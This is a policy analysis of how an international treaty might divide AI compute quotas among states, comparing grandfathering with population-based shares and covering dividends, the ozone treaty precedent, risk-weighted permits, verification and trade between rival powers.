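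Singer suggested that other states refuse to recognise a corrupt dictatorship as the rightful seller of its country's quota. An international authority would sell the quota and hold the money in trust until the country had a government likely to spend it on the people. China and Russia seem unlikely to let such a body judge governments. A treaty could set narrower conditions, such as published accounts, but each condition would give some states a reason to stay out.

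Allocating quotas by population rewards governments regardless of their conduct, but so does allocating them by existing shares, although that rewards different governments, chiefly the US government. The objection is therefore to giving governments valuable rights at all.

If the claims belong to individuals, the obvious solution is to pay them directly. Feasta, an Irish think tank, proposed a similar scheme for carbon called Cap and Share, in which every adult would receive an equal certificate and sell it through a bank to the companies that import or extract fossil fuels. For compute, each certificate would cover only 0.006 of a permit and be a nuisance to trade, so a central body would do better to sell the permits and distribute the money. A payment of thirty dollars a year would justify a transfer by mobile phone but not much paperwork. Governments could still tax the payment away,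 and some wouldn't let a foreign body pay their citizens at all.

### A national dividend equalises only within the nation

Plan A leaves the money with governments but has them pay much of it out as a Citizen's Dividend. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, analyse this design along with other ways of spreading the gains from AI. They treat selling compute and robot permits and paying out the revenue as a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income. Chip owners pay when they buy permits, and every resident receives the same amount, so everyone gets part of what the chips earn even though a few people still own them. Companies would also find this harder to evade than an ordinary tax on capital, because they must buy the permits before they build.

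In their model, once AI can do every essential task, software becomes abundant and physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the bottleneck. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of that capital, and the dividend keeps pace because it is paid from that income. A tax on AI services would eventually raise very little, because their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

Growiec and colleagues measure inequality among the people of one country, which can give strange results when foreigners own the capital. If more of the profits go abroad, measured inequality at home may fall, because the richest residents have lost income, while the country as a whole gets poorer. For a world in which machines do all the work, they cite the view that people would need a basic income that a global body administers. They don't discuss how to divide permits among states, but extending their analysis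 is straightforward. If each government pays out the full value of its quota equally, every inhabitant receives

dividend = A[w(s/p) + (1 − w)]

where *A* is the world's rent per person, *s* and *p* are the country's shares of compute and population, and *w* is the weight on existing shares. Nothing in the formula varies within a country. All the inequality between countries comes from the ratio *s/p* and the weight that negotiators give it.

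With *A* at $30, the formula gives these annual dividends per inhabitant:

| | Grandfathering | Equal mix | Population-based shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $516 | $273 | $30 |
| China | $18 | $24 | $30 |
| European Union | $28 | $29 | $30 |
| India | $3 | $17 | $30 |
| Rest of the world | $6 | $18 | $30 |

Under grandfathering, an American would receive about 150 times as much as an Indian, even if both governments divided their money equally among their citizens. Under the population rule, everyone would receive the same dividend, but American companies would have to buy most of their permits abroad, and their customers and shareholders would bear the cost.

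These sums are small for most Americans, but Plan A's dividends would not be. If governments divided the money for its 2032 American dividend among all the world's adults, each would get about $2,000, which is most of a year's income for many people in poor countries.

### Selling to one large buyer

Since the United States would be the only buyer in the allocation table, it could push the permit price down and keep much of the rent that the population rule was supposed to share out. Agarwal and Narain's fixed price would remove that power, provided the treaty also obliged states to sell. But the right price would be hard to choose. In the earlier example of States A and B, it was 40. At a price of 60, A would buy only 40 permits instead of 60. At a price of 20, B would want to keep more permits for itself and would again sell only 40, unless the treaty forced it to sell more. An error of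 20 in either direction would therefore waste as much as market power did.

In a common auction, every state would put all the permits in its quota up for sale, companies everywhere could bid, and the states would divide the revenue by population. The US sulphur dioxide programme did something similar on a small scale. Its regulator withheld nearly 3 percent of the permits each year, auctioned them and returned the money to the power companies. Sellers in such an auction can't hold permits back to raise the price. A government that coordinated its companies' bids could still keep the price low, so the treaty might need a minimum price. States that wanted a guaranteed supply of compute might also refuse to put all their permits up for sale, because their companies could be outbid.

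### Which year's population?

The baseline date matters less for people than for chips, because no government can triple its population in a year. It still matters to China, whose population the United Nations expects to fall from about 1.41 billion to about 1.26 billion by 2050, while the world's grows to 9.7 billion. If the treaty updated its population figures, China's share of the quota would drop from 17 to 13 percent. With today's compute and a permit price of $5,000, its annual income from selling permits would fall from $17.5 billion to less than $8 billion. China would therefore want a fixed date, while Nigeria, whose population is growing quickly, would want regular updates.

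Critics of equal shares worry that updating the shares as populations change would reward countries for having more people. At $5,000 a permit, each additional inhabitant would bring in about $30 a year, far less than a child costs. The worry is more serious if payments reach thousands of dollars, as Plan A's figures imply, particularly where families are poor and each child has a share.

Counting population at a fixed date removes that incentive, but a child born later would add nothing to her country's share. The *Equity Primer* from Agarwal and Narain's organisation, the Centre for Science and Environment, rejects grandfathering as "a freeze in global inequality", yet it calculates one version of each person's entitlement using 1990 population levels. If those levels stayed fixed, Knight's complaint that grandfathering ignores people born too late to claim anything would apply here too.

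Singer's better solution was to use forecasts of each country's population several decades ahead. Countries with many young people would get credit for growth that is already on its way, and a country that grew more slowly than forecast would end up with more quota per person. A compute treaty could adopt United Nations forecasts for each year and keep them even if they turned out wrong.

Counting only adults, as Plan A's dividend does, would also reduce the incentive to have children, but it would give smaller quotas to countries with young populations. More than half of Niger's people are under 18, compared with about a fifth of China's. Counting everyone seems fairer if parents can collect a child's share.

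Population figures can be wrong too. Nigeria last held a census in 2006, and many Nigerians disputed it. Overstating a population of 240 million by 5 percent would bring in about $360 million a year at $5,000 a permit. But the United Nations already makes its own estimates from surveys and records of births and deaths, and overstating a population by 12 million would be harder to hide than smuggling in a few hundred thousand chips.

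### The ozone treaty's limit per person

Governments have used population in a treaty on a manufactured product before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase down CFCs, then used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later amendments banned them. The treaty mostly used grandfathering for rich countries, basing their limits on what they had produced and consumed in 1986. China and India used very little but wanted refrigerators, and a 1986 baseline would have left them with almost nothing.

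UNEP's *Article 5*, the UN Environment Programme's text of the terms for developing countries, gives ten extra years to any of them that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per inhabitant. In the meantime their use could grow, but not beyond 0.3 kilograms per person. (A second group of chemicals had a limit of 0.2 kilograms.) When the cuts began, each country started from

baseline = the lower of average use in 1995–97 and 0.3 kg × population.

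Population therefore set a ceiling on each country's baseline but gave no country a right to quota beyond what it had used. A country that used 0.05 kilograms per person in 1995–97 got a baseline of 0.05. This entitlement is much weaker than the one Agarwal and Narain wanted for carbon, but it allowed more CFCs than they would have, since they thought no country should make them at all.

The treaty also used per-person limits elsewhere. In the *Montreal Protocol*, a clause that mainly suited the Soviet Union let a country add the output of factories already under construction to its 1986 production if it finished them by the end of 1990 and its consumption stayed below 0.5 kilograms per person. Another clause, in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), lets developed countries transfer part of their allowance for HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced many CFCs,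 but only to other developed countries that used no more than 0.25 kilograms of CFCs per person in 1989. A similar clause in a compute treaty would stop the United States from buying permits but let countries with few chips buy them.

For later chemicals, developing countries' baselines were no longer based on population. Their limits on HCFCs start from average use in 2009 and 2010, and their limits on HFCs, a still later group, start from recent use of both HCFCs and HFCs. By then many of these countries had industries of their own, so past use probably suited them better as a baseline than it had in 1987.

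A similar ceiling for compute would leave the largest holder's starting allocation unchanged and give everyone else room to grow. The United States now has about 100 H100-equivalents per thousand inhabitants, China 3.5 and India 0.7. The CFC ceiling was roughly a quarter of American use per person in the mid-1980s, and a compute ceiling set at a quarter of the current American level would let China grow about sevenfold and India nearly fortyfold. If every other country grew to that level while the United States stayed where it is, the world would have nearly five times today's compute, so the ceiling couldn't replace a tighter worldwide cap. Negotiators in Montreal didn't have to fit their ceilings to a fixed world total, and they could later tighten the treaty until nobody was allowed any CFCs.

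## How does compute differ from carbon emissions?

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. Carbon markets rely on this, because it lets companies trade permits across borders without changing the total damage. The harm from compute depends on how it is used. The same chip can be used to answer homework questions or to help train a dangerous model, and the harm also depends on how many other chips work alongside it and how careful their owner is. Emissions policy is therefore an imperfect guide to dividing compute, and some of the differences change the case for both existing shares and population as the basis for quotas.

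### How much compute does a dangerous training run need?

A cap on total compute limits dangerous training only loosely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Four of these would forbid training runs above a certain size, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents would finish a run of 10^27 operations in about two months and one of 10^24 in under an hour and a half. (The running times are arithmetic, not Koopmanschap and Barten's.)

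If the cap is 50 million H100-equivalents, one unit in the allocation table is 500,000, or 1% of the cap. About 19 countries, including Ethiopia, Vietnam and Egypt, would receive at least that much if quotas were divided by population. If they were divided by existing shares (grandfathering), the United States, China, India and perhaps a few others would.

Whether this counts against the population rule depends on what people fear most. Grandfathering looks safer if the danger grows with the number of states that can train a frontier model, while population-based shares look safer if the danger comes from one country or company getting far ahead of everyone else. AI 2040 warns that even if companies learn to control superintelligent AI, a tiny group could end up in charge of all of it.

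But most of those 19 countries would probably sell most of their permits rather than use them. If trade works well, the chips and the danger end up in the same places under both rules, so the harm from compute is no reason to prefer either rule. That harm does make trade riskier, because selling a compute permit to a rival, unlike selling a carbon permit, may leave a state less safe.

### Permits weighted by risk

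Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, concedes that "compute is not harm" and proposes to adjust the permits. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute for them. Developers would then need

permits = compute × risk multiplier

where the multiplier depends on independent evaluations. (Christoph describes this in words and gives no numbers.) With a multiplier of 0.8, a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 80,000 permits, while a developer with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2 would need 200,000. Safety work would save developers money. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

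This makes sense inside one country, where a regulator has authority over every developer. Among states, the multiplier would become a second way to divide the cap, because the compute a state can run is its quota divided by its multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.7 on its training, China could run only 10 units of compute on its population-based quota of 17, no more than grandfathering would give it. Neither government would agree to quotas before it knew who set the multipliers.

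Christoph compares the scheme to banking rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Those rules show how politics can influence the weights. Central bankers and supervisors from a dozen rich countries wrote the first international version, the Basel Accord of 1988. It based the weights for loans to governments more on membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, than on risk. Loans to OECD governments had a weight of zero, while foreign-currency loans to most other governments had full weight. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, and each had a financial crisis within a year.

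A compute treaty could reduce this problem by weighting activities instead of countries. For example, a training run above a certain size might need twice as many permits wherever it took place. Negotiators would still argue over the list of activities, since only a few countries do the largest runs, but they wouldn't have to publicly declare one government less trustworthy than another. Basing weights on safeguards would be harder, because each side would have to accept evaluations of its own companies by people the other side trusts.

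Weights for safeguards would probably favour the countries that already have the most compute, since they also have most of the evaluators and safety researchers. Christoph would use some of the money from permit auctions to build up auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them. Until then, a country new to AI could receive a large quota under population-based shares, but its companies could need more permits than an American company for the same work.

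### Better algorithms stretch every permit

An efficient furnace makes more steel per tonne of carbon dioxide, but each tonne still does the same damage. A better algorithm makes a compute permit more useful, but it can also make the permit more dangerous, because it lets a company train a more capable model with the same chips.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every 9 months. Ho and colleagues estimated 8 months for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, or a doubling about every 6 months.

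If algorithms double the value of compute every *d* months, a permit does this many times as much work after three years:

gain = 2^(36/d)

| Months per doubling | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 9 | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 8 | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 6 | 4 times | 64 times |
| 5 | 5.3 times | 147 times |

The estimates all date from before AI systems did much of the research at AI companies, so the present rate could be higher. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure how much it will speed up progress in AI capabilities. Everything below uses the 9-month figure, which is cautious.

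At that rate, a government would have to cut the cap by 60 percent a year to hold capabilities at today's level. Plan A's cap instead grows fourfold a year, so what people can do with the permitted compute would grow tenfold a year, and about a thousandfold in three years. Negotiators who agree on a number of chips therefore can't promise what those chips will be able to do.

These gains would offset much of the loss from a small quota. Under population-based shares and a cap frozen at present compute, the United States would receive 4.2 units. After three years of better algorithms, those units would do the work of 67 units today, nearly as much as the 72 it has now. American hospitals and software companies could do roughly what they do now, even if no one bought permits abroad. The gains would not restore the country's lead, however, because India's 17.8 units would also have become 16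 times as useful.

States don't all have equally good algorithms, however. If one state is *L* months ahead of another, each of its permits does more work by a factor of

a = 2^(L/d)

A lead of one year makes *a* about 2.5, so if each state has 10 units, the leader can do as much as the other state could with 25. Equal permits per person would therefore not mean equal access to AI, and grandfathering gives the leader a bigger advantage than the shares of chips suggest.

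Trade spreads part of this gain to states with poor algorithms. They can sell their permits at a price that depends on what the best users can do with them, so Ethiopia could profit from Californian research even without access to it.

The leader might then want more permits or fewer. Suppose that every 1 percent fall in the cost of AI work makes customers want *e* percent more of it. At a given permit price, a state whose algorithms are *a* times as good then wants this many times as many permits:

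demand = a^(e − 1)

If *a* is 2.5 and *e* is 2, the leader wants 2.5 times as many permits as before. If *e* is 0.5, it wants about a third fewer. Recent experience suggests that *e* is above 1. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, partly to save on energy, yet emissions from AI kept rising because people used it much more. If that continues, better American algorithms would make American companies want to buy more permits, and the bill under population-based shares would grow.

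An algorithmic lead may not last, though, and a lead of a year or two is a weak reason for a permanently larger quota. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost by running only part of its model for each word and compressing what the model keeps in memory. A state that can't get enough permits would have the same reason to use compute efficiently. Companies also copy each other's methods, and Plan A would make all AI research public, which would remove most of the gap.

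### Chips last, and the cap may grow

Emissions are a flow, so a power station needs new permits every year, and its owner can adjust by burning less coal. Chips are a stock. Their owners bought them to use for years and still have them if a government cuts the quota.

A state could in principle shrink its stock without switching off working chips by letting old ones wear out, but most of the chips are too new for this to happen quickly. If chips last five years and the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year until governments freeze it, owners would retire less than 1 percent of the chips in the first year, 2 percent in the second, 6 in the third, 21 in the fourth and 70 in the fifth. A state that relied on wear would therefore lose less than a tenth of its stock in the first three years and the rest in the next two.

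Five years may also be too short an estimate of a chip's useful life. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the hourly cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in the year to October 2026. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, so these chips have gained value at an age when they would be expected to lose it. A cap on H100-equivalents would make owners keep old chips even longer. A cap on the number of chips would make owners scrap old ones, because they would want to use each permit on the fastest chip available.

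The durability of chips supports dividing quotas by existing shares only while the cap is tight. If the cap grows quickly, the main question becomes how to divide the increase, which has no close parallel in climate policy. A carbon cap shrinks, so every country asks to give up less than the others. Under a growing compute cap, a country could accept a smaller share and still have more chips every year.

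Saving permits is also riskier for compute than for carbon. Many carbon markets allow it, because a tonne emitted next year does about as much damage as a tonne emitted today. But if states could save compute permits, one of them could collect several years' worth and use them all at once. Under population-based shares, India would have nearly 16 units to spare each year. After three years it could have 47 saved units on top of its 17.8 for the fourth year. That would let India, or a buyer of its permits, run about two thirds as much compute as the whole world has now. Whoever used the permits would still need the chips, but a treaty meant to prevent sudden jumps in AI should probably make permits expire.

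Last year's computing doesn't use up next year's cap, but the models that companies trained with it still exist. Plan A keeps existing models in service while it pauses training, so the countries that used the most compute before the deal would keep earning money from their models. A defender of population-based shares could argue that these countries have had a head start and don't need a larger quota as well.

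### Quotas without chips

Any country that can mine coal or buy oil can use a carbon permit, but to use a compute permit it needs chips that depend on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

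Under population-based shares, India's permits would exceed its chips by nearly 16 units. Filling that gap would take about 7.9 million H100-equivalents, which would cost around $280 billion at $35,000 each. India would also have to find the chips. According to Hindustan Times, established suppliers of computing power already require multi-year contracts with larger down payments, and new data centres take years to build. The United States would have the opposite problem, with nearly 68 units of working chips for which it would need to buy permits.

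If the aim is to pay India, it can sell its permits whether or not it can buy chips. If the aim is to give India secure access to compute, the permits may be of little use without a right to buy chips, because the governments that control the supply could refuse to sell, as Washington already does with China. A population rule would therefore also need a promise from the supplying countries to sell chips, while grandfathering would not, at least at the start.

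Chipmakers could also take much of the scarcity rent. Suppose companies would pay $1,000 a year for a permit, as in the earlier example, and one supplier then raises its price by $800 a year per chip. Companies would then pay only $200 for a permit, and since the cap fixes how many chips they can run, the supplier would sell as many as before. It could keep raising its price until the permit was worth almost nothing. If chipmakers took four fifths of the rent when permits would otherwise cost $5,000, the American payment under population-based shares would fall from $170 billion to $34 billion a year, and most of the money would go to chipmakers' shareholders instead of people in India or Nigeria.

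Oil exporters could also raise prices to capture permit rent under a carbon cap, but there are many of them, and drivers and power companies can switch to electricity or wind. Nvidia has competitors too, such as AMD and Google. TSMC makes chips for all three, so it might be better able than any of them to raise prices. A minimum price for permits would help, because a chipmaker that raised its price would then lose sales. Without a minimum, the choice between existing shares and population could matter less than the allocation table suggests, because there would be less rent to divide.

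Compute quotas would have a large enforcement advantage over carbon targets because a few companies could stop delivering chips to a country that exceeded its quota. Nobody could stop deliveries of coal to a country that exceeded its emissions target. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call this ability to deny access "excludability" and note that data, algorithms and trained models lack it. The United States and its allies would hold most of the power to cut off chips, so China would probably see it as a threat as well as a safeguard. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling", in which countries build separate supply chains to escape such controls, among the risks of governing compute.

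### Counting chips is easier than checking their use

Christoph argues that compute is even easier to measure than carbon, because cloud companies already record and bill every hour of use. This is mostly true of the amount of compute used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that parties could verify the amount of compute, its rough location and its division between training and running models now or in the near future. But inspectors can work out the damage from the quantity of carbon emitted, and they can't do the same for compute. Uranium, to which Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix, may be a better comparison, because inspectors can weigh it but its owner decides whether it goes into a reactor or a bomb.

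Koopmanschap and Barten divide inspectors' work into three parts: making sure that known data centres follow the rules, that every new chip goes to a known data centre, and that nobody has a hidden stock of old chips. They expect the first two to remain possible even if the rules have to cover much smaller amounts of compute. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the facilities get smaller.

According to Epoch AI data, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest probably has known owners too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips are about 5 percent of the total, as much as the European Union has and more than twice as much as India has.

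An error of that size matters more under grandfathering, because a country's quota would depend on how many of the missing chips it could claim. Population-based shares depend on population figures, which are much more reliable than chip counts. Under either rule, inspectors would still have to find the chips to enforce the cap. The problem also shrinks if the cap grows. At fourfold annual growth, a million hidden chips would drop from 5 percent of the world's stock to less than 0.1 percent in three years, as long as inspectors tracked all the new ones.

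Koopmanschap and Barten look only at whether checking is technically possible. They leave out legal and political obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other, which could be the hardest part of a quota treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about building checks into the chips. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. The board also suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. These might work for a few sensitive projects, but not for all the compute a national quota would cover.

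### A quota for AI research alone?

If most of the danger comes from building more capable AI, governments could limit the compute used for research without limiting what hospitals, banks and chatbots use. Fist and colleagues want policy to target only the development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread of existing AI. A quota on research compute would do this better than a quota on all compute, if compliance could be verified.

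In November 2026, Dean and Larsen, who helped write Plan A, published a method for checking how AI companies use their compute. Under *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each company would log all its computing, convert it into a common unit and sort it by purpose. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In a made-up example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make AI more capable and 19 percent to serve customers; after the recommended shift, it uses about 20 percent for capabilities and 51 percent for customers. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of progress by AI systems that improve themselves, by a year.

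Dean and Larsen's method is for companies, and applying it to states raises problems. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define, and they count any work that makes AI more capable, even if that work also makes AI safer. Each company would classify its own work, partly with AI and partly by hand, before the auditor checked the result. A company and its auditor might settle doubtful cases quietly, but two rival governments would have money and military strength at stake in each one. Armies and intelligence agencies also run AI, and they are unlikely to let foreign auditors read their logs.

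Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6 percent of all the compute audited, a company that reported using 20 percent for research might be using 26 percent, nearly a third more than its limit. For the United States, the same error would be 4.3 units, or twice India's total compute.

A quota for research would also require counting chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research fails if companies can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors would need a full inventory and a reliable account of what each chip was doing. Lifland also warns against limiting only large training runs, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms in the meantime and progress could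 jump when training resumed. A quota that also covered research experiments would slow those gains. If better algorithms doubled the work a permit allows every 18 months instead of every 9, a permit would allow 4 times as much work after three years instead of 16.

If auditors could do all this, the choice between the two rules would involve less money. Suppose research could use a fifth of present compute, or 20 units. Under population-based shares, the United States would receive 0.84 units. To do 72 percent of the world's AI research, it would have to buy another 13.6 units. At $5,000 a permit, these would cost $34 billion a year instead of $170 billion. Research permits would probably cost more than $5,000, because companies would be competing for a much smaller supply. But customers outside AI research would no longer need permits, so the argument that poor countries need a quota to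 develop would be much weaker.

Governments might try to avoid the argument about shares by giving every country the same percentage limit. If each could use 20 percent of its compute for research, the United States could use 14.4 units, China 2 and India 0.4, which is the same result as grandfathering a research quota of 20 units. A percentage limit would also be easier to manipulate than ordinary grandfathering, because a country could raise its research allowance at any time by building more data centres.

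## Should rival states be allowed to trade quotas?

When a neutral country sells compute permits to one of two rivals, the sale may make the other rival less safe. The buyer and seller have little reason to consider that harm. Free trade can therefore move permits to whoever pays most and still leave the states worse off than if nobody had used the permits.

### Paying to keep something from a rival

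*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies this kind of sale with Ukraine in mind. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. The United States and Russia had no use for them, but both feared that another country would buy them. Both powers rewarded Ukraine for agreeing to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million for dismantling weapons and a further $200 million, and Russia probably cancelled debts of about $900 million. In the paper's model, a buyer that doesn't get the item cares who does.

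The same reasoning applies to compute quotas. Suppose a neutral state auctions a block of quota to two rivals, A and B. In this made-up example, A would gain 10 from using the block and lose 30 if B got it, while B would gain 20 from using it and lose 25 if A got it. A will therefore pay up to 40, the 10 it would gain plus the 30 it would avoid losing. B will pay up to 45, so it wins at a price of about 40.

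| | A | B | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the block or pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B wins the auction and pays 40 | −30 | −20 | 40 | −10 |
| The seller keeps the block and charges both rivals | −30 | −25 | 55 | 0 |
| A and B each pay 10 to retire the block | −10 | −10 | 20 | 0 |

B's gain of 20 is smaller than A's loss of 30, so the two rivals are 10 worse off in total, even before counting what B pays. B also pays twice what the block is worth to it in use, but still prefers this to losing the auction, which would have cost it 25.

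The auction sells the block to the less harmful of the two bidders, because A and B together would have been 15 worse off if A had won. But it can't produce the best outcome, which is for the block to go unused. The rivals could agree not to bid, but each would be tempted to cheat. If A stayed away, B could buy the block for almost nothing and gain nearly 20.

Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller can earn more than it would from an ordinary auction. In this example, it would keep the block and charge A 30 and B 25. Each state would pay because the seller threatens to let the other have the block if that state refuses. The block stays unused, which is the best outcome for the three states together, but the seller collects 55 for something that may have been worthless to it.

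That result holds only if the rivals believe the seller's threats. The model also assumes a single indivisible item, whereas a state can sell quota in small pieces. And it assumes that the seller knows how much each rival stands to gain or lose. Governments would have good reason to hide this, especially how dangerous their own plans were.

Jehiel and colleagues also consider a case with two buyers in which the seller doesn't know how much each values the item or how much harm each would do with it. Each of these amounts is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The possible harm raises the seller's best minimum price from 0.5 to 0.75, so the seller keeps the item 56 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. (These percentages are calculated from their prices.) The seller still makes some bad sales, because a buyer that values the item at 0.8 can win it even if that buyer would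 do harm of 0.9.

### Who is selling?

A government that sells quota to its rival counts the harm to itself when it sets the price, so direct sales between rivals may be less dangerous than they sound. If A owned the block, it would ask B for at least 40, which is 10 for the lost use and 30 for the harm. A neutral seller would not need to add the 30.

Private companies may not count the harm either. An American company that valued the block at 10 would sell it for 15 to a Chinese company that valued it at 20, even if the sale left the United States 30 worse off. Growiec and colleagues quote Plan A as giving permits to the highest bidder and letting companies trade them freely. If companies could also trade permits with companies in a rival state, each government would probably want a veto over its own companies' sales.

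Rival governments can also pay each other to leave quota unused. If B owned the block, A would pay up to 30 for B to retire it, and B would accept anything above 20. If A owned it, B would pay up to 25 and A would accept anything above 10. They could make either deal without a neutral seller playing them off against each other, though inspectors would have to confirm that nobody used the block.

A ban that covered only sales between the United States and China would therefore stop some of the less worrying trades. It would also change little, because under population-based shares China would supply only 7 of the 67.8 units the United States needed to buy.

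### How much would be for sale?

Dividing quotas by population would give states other than the United States and China far more quota than dividing them by existing shares. In the allocation table, the European Union, India and the rest of the world would together have about 61 units to sell. If the United States bought them all, it would hold 65 units and China 17, while if China bought them all, it would hold 78 and the United States 4.

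China couldn't get enough chips to use anything like 78 units soon, but it could hurt the United States by buying permits and leaving them idle, so that American data centres had to switch off. The United States did something similar in 1997 when it bought MiG-29 fighters from Moldova, largely to keep Iran from getting them. At $5,000 a permit, all 61 units would cost about $152 billion a year, which either government could raise if it thought its security depended on it.

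Washington and Beijing would bid up the price of quotas out of fear of each other, which would help countries selling quotas, such as India and Nigeria. But the sellers' income would then depend on the rivalry continuing, and the price would no longer reflect how useful compute was. A hospital would have to pay more for compute because of the rivalry.

Many of the sellers wouldn't be neutral. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists India and the EU as members of an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of AI technology. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil and ten African countries among the 29 founders of another body, which grew out of a Chinese proposal. If India and the EU sold only to the United States, the American total would rise by 16 units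 to about 20, but the rivals would still compete for most of the rest. Joining either group is also a much weaker commitment than promising not to sell to the other side.

The sellers might become rivals themselves. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computing infrastructure and build competitive frontier models, although they would probably need much more investment to keep up. Under population-based shares, such a group could also pool its quotas.

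With existing shares, the rivals would have few spare permits to compete for at first, because states other than the United States and China would hold 18 units and would already be using all of them. A growing cap could change this quickly. If the cap grew fourfold in a year, those states would hold 72 units, and any that couldn't buy chips fast enough would have permits to spare.

Dividing quotas by existing shares would set the American lead over China at about seven to one, a drawback for anyone who fears one country getting too far ahead. China could narrow the gap by buying quota. If trade were banned, it could do so only through better algorithms, cheating or a new negotiation.

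### What a ban on trade would cost

A ban would prevent all these sales, but the value lost would depend heavily on the allocation rule. In the earlier example of two states sharing 100 units, free trade left State A with 80 units, State B with 20 and a total value of 7,400 under either rule. Without trade, each state can use only its own quota.

Under the 75/25 split, which represents existing shares, banning trade loses only 25 of the 7,400, because A is just 5 units short of its efficient use. Under the 20/80 split, which represents population-based shares, the ban loses 3,400. A has only 20 units and would gain 100 from one more, while B leaves 20 of its 80 units idle because it gets no value from using more than 60.

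The ban also removes most of B's gain from the population rule. With free trade, switching from 75/25 to 20/80 makes B 2,200 better off at A's expense. Without trade, B gains only about 610 from the switch, while A loses nearly 4,000.

Under population-based shares, a ban on trading quotas would require the United States to switch off 67.8 of its current 72 units of compute. Other countries would hold permits for that compute but lack the chips to use them. The World Bank reports that the United States has 200 times as many servers per inhabitant as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. Servers are a crude guide to AI capacity, but many poor countries clearly couldn't use their permits soon. About two thirds of the world's AI compute would stop running until owners moved the chips or other countries bought new ones.

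The efficiency case for existing shares is therefore strongest when security concerns rule out trade. If states can trade quotas in a competitive market, the two rules are equally efficient. In the earlier example, the population rule loses about 5 percent of the total value when one state can set the price, and 46 percent when there is no trade.

But existing shares become less efficient as other countries catch up. In the earlier variant where B catches up, efficient use is 60 units in A and 40 in B. Without trade, the 75/25 split loses 225 and the 20/80 split loses 1,600. Companies could correct an outdated allocation by trading, but if trade were banned, governments would have to renegotiate it.

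These figures include only the compute's value to its users. Suppose each unit either state uses also harms its rival by a fixed amount. As long as that amount is below 40, the value of the last unit under free trade, the best split is still 80/20. Above 40, it would be better for both states to leave some permits unused. If both states fear each other's compute equally, they therefore have a reason to lower the cap. The case for restricting trade is stronger if one state would do more harm than the other, or if the danger depends on how far ahead one of them gets.

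### Limits on what a state may hold

A treaty could allow trade but limit how much quota any one state may hold. In the two-state example, this avoids most of the loss from a ban on trade, because the first permits A buys are worth the most to it. The table assumes a 20/80 starting split and no price manipulation by either side.

| Most permits A may buy | A uses | B uses | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
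| 0 | 20 | 60 | 3,400 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Letting A buy 20 permits recovers more than half the loss, and B gives up nothing because those permits would otherwise go unused. Letting A buy 40 recovers nearly nine tenths of the loss.

Negotiators would still have to choose the limits. A common limit of 72 units would let the United States keep all its chips but would hardly restrain China. A common limit of 40 would make the United States switch off 32 units. Separate limits would amount to a ratio like the ones in the naval treaty. The first allocation would then mainly determine who got paid, because the limits would determine who could use the compute.

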